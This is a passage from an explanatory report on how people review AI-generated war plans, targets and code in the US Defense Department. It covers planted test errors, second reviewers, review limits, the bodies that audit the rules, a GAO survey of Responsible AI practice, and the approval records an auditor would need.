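The drawback is that judging a target from the beginning takes nearly as long as working without the tool. An officer with 30 strikes to check in an hour might do it only for the five nearest to civilian buildings. It is also impractical for a programmer to write a large change herself before reading the model's version. Before opening the code, she could instead write down what the change should do and which cases might break it, such as a clock in another time zone.

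A second remedy is to plant known errors. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they find. A headquarters could add an invalid target to a rehearsal copy of a plan, and a software team could put a known fault into a test branch. Planted errors might also reduce the complacency that Lyell and Coiera found with very accurate aids, because reviewers would see mistakes more often.

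Planting errors makes it possible to measure the catch rate, but a precise estimate takes many trials. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 89%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, since an error as obvious as a hospital labelled as a tank factory would test very little. Nobody should plant a false target in a live plan, because if reviewers missed it, it could lead to a real strike.

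A second reviewer would help more by checking different material, such as the source reports, than by repeating the first reviewer's work. Two people who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, which in the invented example would reduce missed errors from about 1.7 to 0.7 a week. But if both read the same summary, they will probably miss many of the same errors, and each may relax because the other is checking. They would also need twice the hours. If they had to share the original 20 hours, each would have about seven minutes per change.

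The second reviewer could be another AI model, which would be much cheaper. He et al. caution that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers. An AI reviewer built on the same model that produced the work may also miss the same errors.

The last remedy is to limit how much reviewers have to check, so that each item gets enough attention. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go without human review. The Department of War advises its software teams to write explicit review criteria, because experience in reviewing human code may not carry over to AI output. It also says that inspecting hundreds of AI-generated tests by eye doesn't provide meaningful assurance, and that reviewers need tools suited to the job. The advice is sensible, but the guidance doesn't report any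 trial of it.

In the invented example, a strict limit of 40 changes a week would restore the 30 minutes but give up the whole gain in output. A team could lose less of that gain by applying the limit only to critical functions. For a targeting staff, the enemy also partly sets the pace, and a missile launcher may fire while its file waits in a queue. The staff could exempt urgent targets from the limit and still apply it to buildings, which are usually still there the next day.

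The organisation has to give a reviewer the authority to refuse, since none of these remedies does. That means requiring her sign-off before work goes ahead and accepting the delay when she withholds it.

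## Audits and oversight of the rules

An officer who signs a plan knows whether she read it, but other people can find out only by watching her work or examining records. Six groups can check. Those closest to the work usually see the most, but they are the least independent of the people who want it finished.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| The programme's own staff | Logs, code, test results and the people involved | They can hold up a release, unless their manager overrules them |
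| The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division | Mostly what the services and agencies share with it | Little; it supports policy that others carry out |
| The operational test office | Any Pentagon records its director considers necessary, and trials with real operators | Major weapons need its report before full production |
| The inspector general | Nearly all Pentagon records | Evidence from outsiders, by subpoena; can only recommend changes |
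| The Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, apart from some intelligence activities | Can sue for records; can only recommend changes |
| Congress | Whatever it asks for and the Pentagon provides | Testimony and documents, by subpoena; new laws and budget cuts |

Operational testers could produce the best evidence on whether human review works, for example by planting errors in a realistic exercise with serving officers. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and the administration's proposed budget cut would shrink it further. A test before fielding also can't show how people will review a tool's output a year later, once they trust it.

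The Pentagon's inspector general can examine real operations, but the defense secretary can stop an audit that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he decides that national security requires it. Congress must then be notified. An audit of AI-drafted war plans or target lists would probably need that kind of information. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general, which may make their successors more cautious.

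The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the defense secretary can't cancel its reviews. But it depends on the Pentagon for information about what there is to audit, and GAO has reported that an early inventory of the department's AI projects left out classified ones.

### What GAO asked ten officials

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the review in 2024. GAO selected ten parts of the department and asked each about one use of AI. Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses by February 2026 and told GAO that the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

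According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten organizations surveyed were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with military intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. Their projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey included no regional commands, so it did not cover Central Command, which used Maven against Iran.

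| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said they were not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 didn't know |
| An oversight body, set up or begun in guidance | 9 |
| Oversight activities, set up or begun in guidance | 7 |
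| Whether sharing tools and good practice would help | 6 said it would |

The six officials who had identified risks may be less worrying than the four who had identified none, because every target-recognition system carries some risk in combat, and a team that has found its risks can address them. The four may have had simple or early-stage projects, or they may not have looked hard enough.

The answers on requirements seem more serious. Requirements list what engineers must build and testers must check. If the requirements for a targeting tool don't include showing the date of each intelligence report, the contractor has no duty to show it, and an officer may approve a target based on a ten-year-old report without any sign of its age. Adding the date after the tool is finished would probably mean changing the contract.

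The three officials who were unsure about monitoring may have had a good reason. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. But if a team waits until deployment to plan monitoring, the software may not save the data the team needs.

At least two of the nine organisations that had set up an oversight body, or begun to, had not started to describe oversight activities in their guidance. An oversight body can therefore exist without anyone having decided what it should inspect or how often.

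In written comments, the Marine Corps told GAO that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where planners are likely to do their most sensitive work. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. Its reviewers could still count a model's errors but would have trouble finding out why it made them.

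### How far the survey can be trusted

GAO cautions that the ten cases can't show how common each of these problems is across the department. Even with a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. Asking one official in each organisation also gives a small agency the same weight as the Army, which may have dozens of projects.

The officials were describing their own work and may have wanted to make it look good. Their unfavourable answers are therefore somewhat more believable than their favourable ones, since an official gains little by admitting that his project doesn't follow the tenets.

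The survey is also older than the report. It began on 12 June 2025 and ended on 14 August, almost four months before GenAI.mil opened and more than a year before Instruction 8430.01 required human approval of critical AI-written code. GAO updated its summaries of the ten projects to March 2026, but the survey answers can't show whether anybody follows the newer rules.

The bigger limit for judging approvals is that the answers concern how organisations set up their projects. Even if all ten had aligned their requirements, set up committees and promised continuous monitoring, an officer using one of those systems could still approve ninety targets in four minutes.

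### A small office and a council without a charter

The Responsible AI Division belongs to the office of the chief digital and AI officer (CDAO). A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. If those three people did nothing but examine the 378 known uses of AI, and each use took one person a day, they would need about six months. Their main job is to provide the rest of the department with guidance, tools and training, rather than to audit it. The services and agencies are responsible for putting the policy into practice.

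A working council is supposed to help those organisations learn from each other. It didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with other work, such as a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said collaboration would have eased problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others had done. Of the 64 pieces of work in a 2022 implementation plan, 29 were still unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

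Since August 2025, the CDAO has reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, instead of the deputy secretary of defense. Some analysts feared that the move would reduce the office's influence, but its acting second-in-command, Andrew Mapes, says it helps the CDAO work faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He may well be right about speed, but the move raises a concern about oversight because the staff who might advise slowing a project down now work for the official in charge of speeding AI up.

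The CDAO may also have a new name, the "Super Intelligence Office". A release in Soldier Systems Daily (2026) describes an office of that name that supports Maven and gives troops tools "at speed and scale". The short description of its mission doesn't mention oversight.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations in an email, but CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the current restructuring. GAO confirmed that neither change had happened by 22 October, but the report had come out only eight days earlier. NPR asked the Pentagon when it would act and got no reply.

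These recommendations could improve the advice that project teams receive. Neither would require anyone to check a single approval.

### Why a memorandum is harder to audit

The six tenets come from a May 2021 memorandum by the deputy secretary of defense. They cover governance, users' trust in the systems, how the department develops and buys AI, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. Czyz told NPR that people who build AI for the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important, but she said they weren't rules: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day ..."

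A Pentagon instruction goes through formal coordination, assigns duties to particular offices, and stays in force until someone changes or cancels it. A memorandum is quicker to issue and easier to forget after its author leaves, but it can also be a binding order. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is a binding memorandum, and it has already changed what the Pentagon demands in contracts. Auditors care most about whether the text gives an identifiable person a duty that he or she can fail to perform.

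Instruction 8430.01 requires human approval for AI-written changes to encryption code. If an auditor finds that a team merged such a change without approval, she can report a violation, and the team has to explain it. The 2021 memorandum encourages monitoring but does not require it, so if she finds that a targeting tool has gone unmonitored for a year, she can report only that the team fell short of a tenet. The team could reply that it followed the tenets as far as its budget allowed, and she would have trouble proving otherwise.

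In a 2024 evaluation, the DoD Inspector General recommended, as a partial remedy, that the CDAO review existing AI guidance, decide what to cancel and what to incorporate into a formal directive and an instruction, and get both approved. GAO's report cites a directive that sets out the CDAO's responsibilities, so the Pentagon seems to have finished at least that part. The directive puts the CDAO in charge of AI policy, but project teams would still need an instruction that specifies what they must do.

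The meaning of Responsible AI has changed. GAO reports that under the January strategy, it involves using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. An auditor assessing a project by that definition might therefore ask whether the supplier had imposed too many limits, as well as whether people could control the system. Because Hegseth wants older guidance to match that strategy, the Pentagon could rewrite the 2021 tenets before anyone has fully applied them.

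### What Congress can add

Congress can make a GAO recommendation mandatory, and GAO has asked it to consider doing so. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, two earlier recommendations remain open. The Pentagon was supposed to define which organisations are responsible for working together on AI, and to assign someone to identify its AI workforce by a set date. Both steps would help auditors, who can't easily hold anyone responsible for a failed review if each office thought another was in charge of it.

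Members of both parties have complained about this. At a hearing in May 2025, Republican Representative Don Bacon said the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In September 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were increasingly concerned about agencies putting adoption and experimentation ahead of governance. Senators can't compel an answer by letter, but a committee with majority support can subpoena records or withhold money.

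The fiscal 2026 defence act also created an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its tasks include assessing how AI could affect commanders' oversight and whether people will be able to override the AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The committee is meant to study systems more advanced than today's, and most of its members lead the organisations that will use them. It could recommend that future systems record human approvals, but it doesn't audit current approvals.

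### The records an auditor would need

To judge whether an approval was more than a formality, an auditor would need to know who gave it, what that person saw, how long they took to decide and how often they refused approval, because each record is easy to misread without the others.

An approval record should give the approver's name and role, so that the auditor can tell whether a programmer approved her own change or whether an officer had the authority to reject a target. It should also include the recommendation and any warnings the approver saw, along with the source documents they opened. If only the finished plan is saved, the auditor cannot tell whether an old date appeared on the approver's screen or was two clicks away.

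Software can measure review time by logging when someone opens an item and when they approve it. Four seconds is too short to check a building against satellite images, but forty minutes might mean careful work or a break. If commanders set a minimum time, some people will wait before clicking, so the log is more useful for finding suspicious cases than for setting a target.

To interpret a refusal rate, an auditor also needs to estimate how many approved targets were invalid. Suppose a tool proposes 600 targets in a week and officers refuse 3 of them. The tool may be excellent, or the officers may be approving targets with little scrutiny. The auditor could pick 60 of the 597 approved targets at random and have experienced analysts check them against the original sources. If the analysts find that 3 of the 60 were invalid, the officers probably approved about 30 invalid targets in total.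 The sample is small, so the real number could plausibly be as low as 6 or as high as 83. Even if it were 6, the officers would have missed two-thirds of the invalid targets.

No armed force is publicly known to collect all four records for AI-assisted work, though some collect parts of them. Signed orders show who approved a US Army plan, and the Navy's Dahlgren division has reported a rejection rate for AI-written code. Instruction 8430.01 requires software teams to record which AI models they used, but not how often reviewers rejected the output. Britain doesn't centrally track which policy documents contain AI-generated text. Like most large software systems, Maven probably logs much of what its users do, but the Pentagon hasn't published any such figures.

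The Senate committee's proposed records and incident repository would help investigators understand what a targeting system did. They would also need to include how long the approver took and what the approver refused, to show how carefully people had checked it.

Collecting all this for targeting would have drawbacks. Anyone who obtained the logs could learn what US forces look for and what they miss, so the logs would need strong protection, and few auditors would have clearance to read them. Officers might also refuse fewer targets if they thought a superior would count each refusal as a delay. The Pentagon has also never passed a financial audit (Fortune, 2026), which raises doubts about its record-keeping.

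Software teams could start much more easily, because their systems normally record who approved each change and when. The Pentagon could study its own code the way He and colleagues studied one civilian company's, if developers mark which changes a model wrote.
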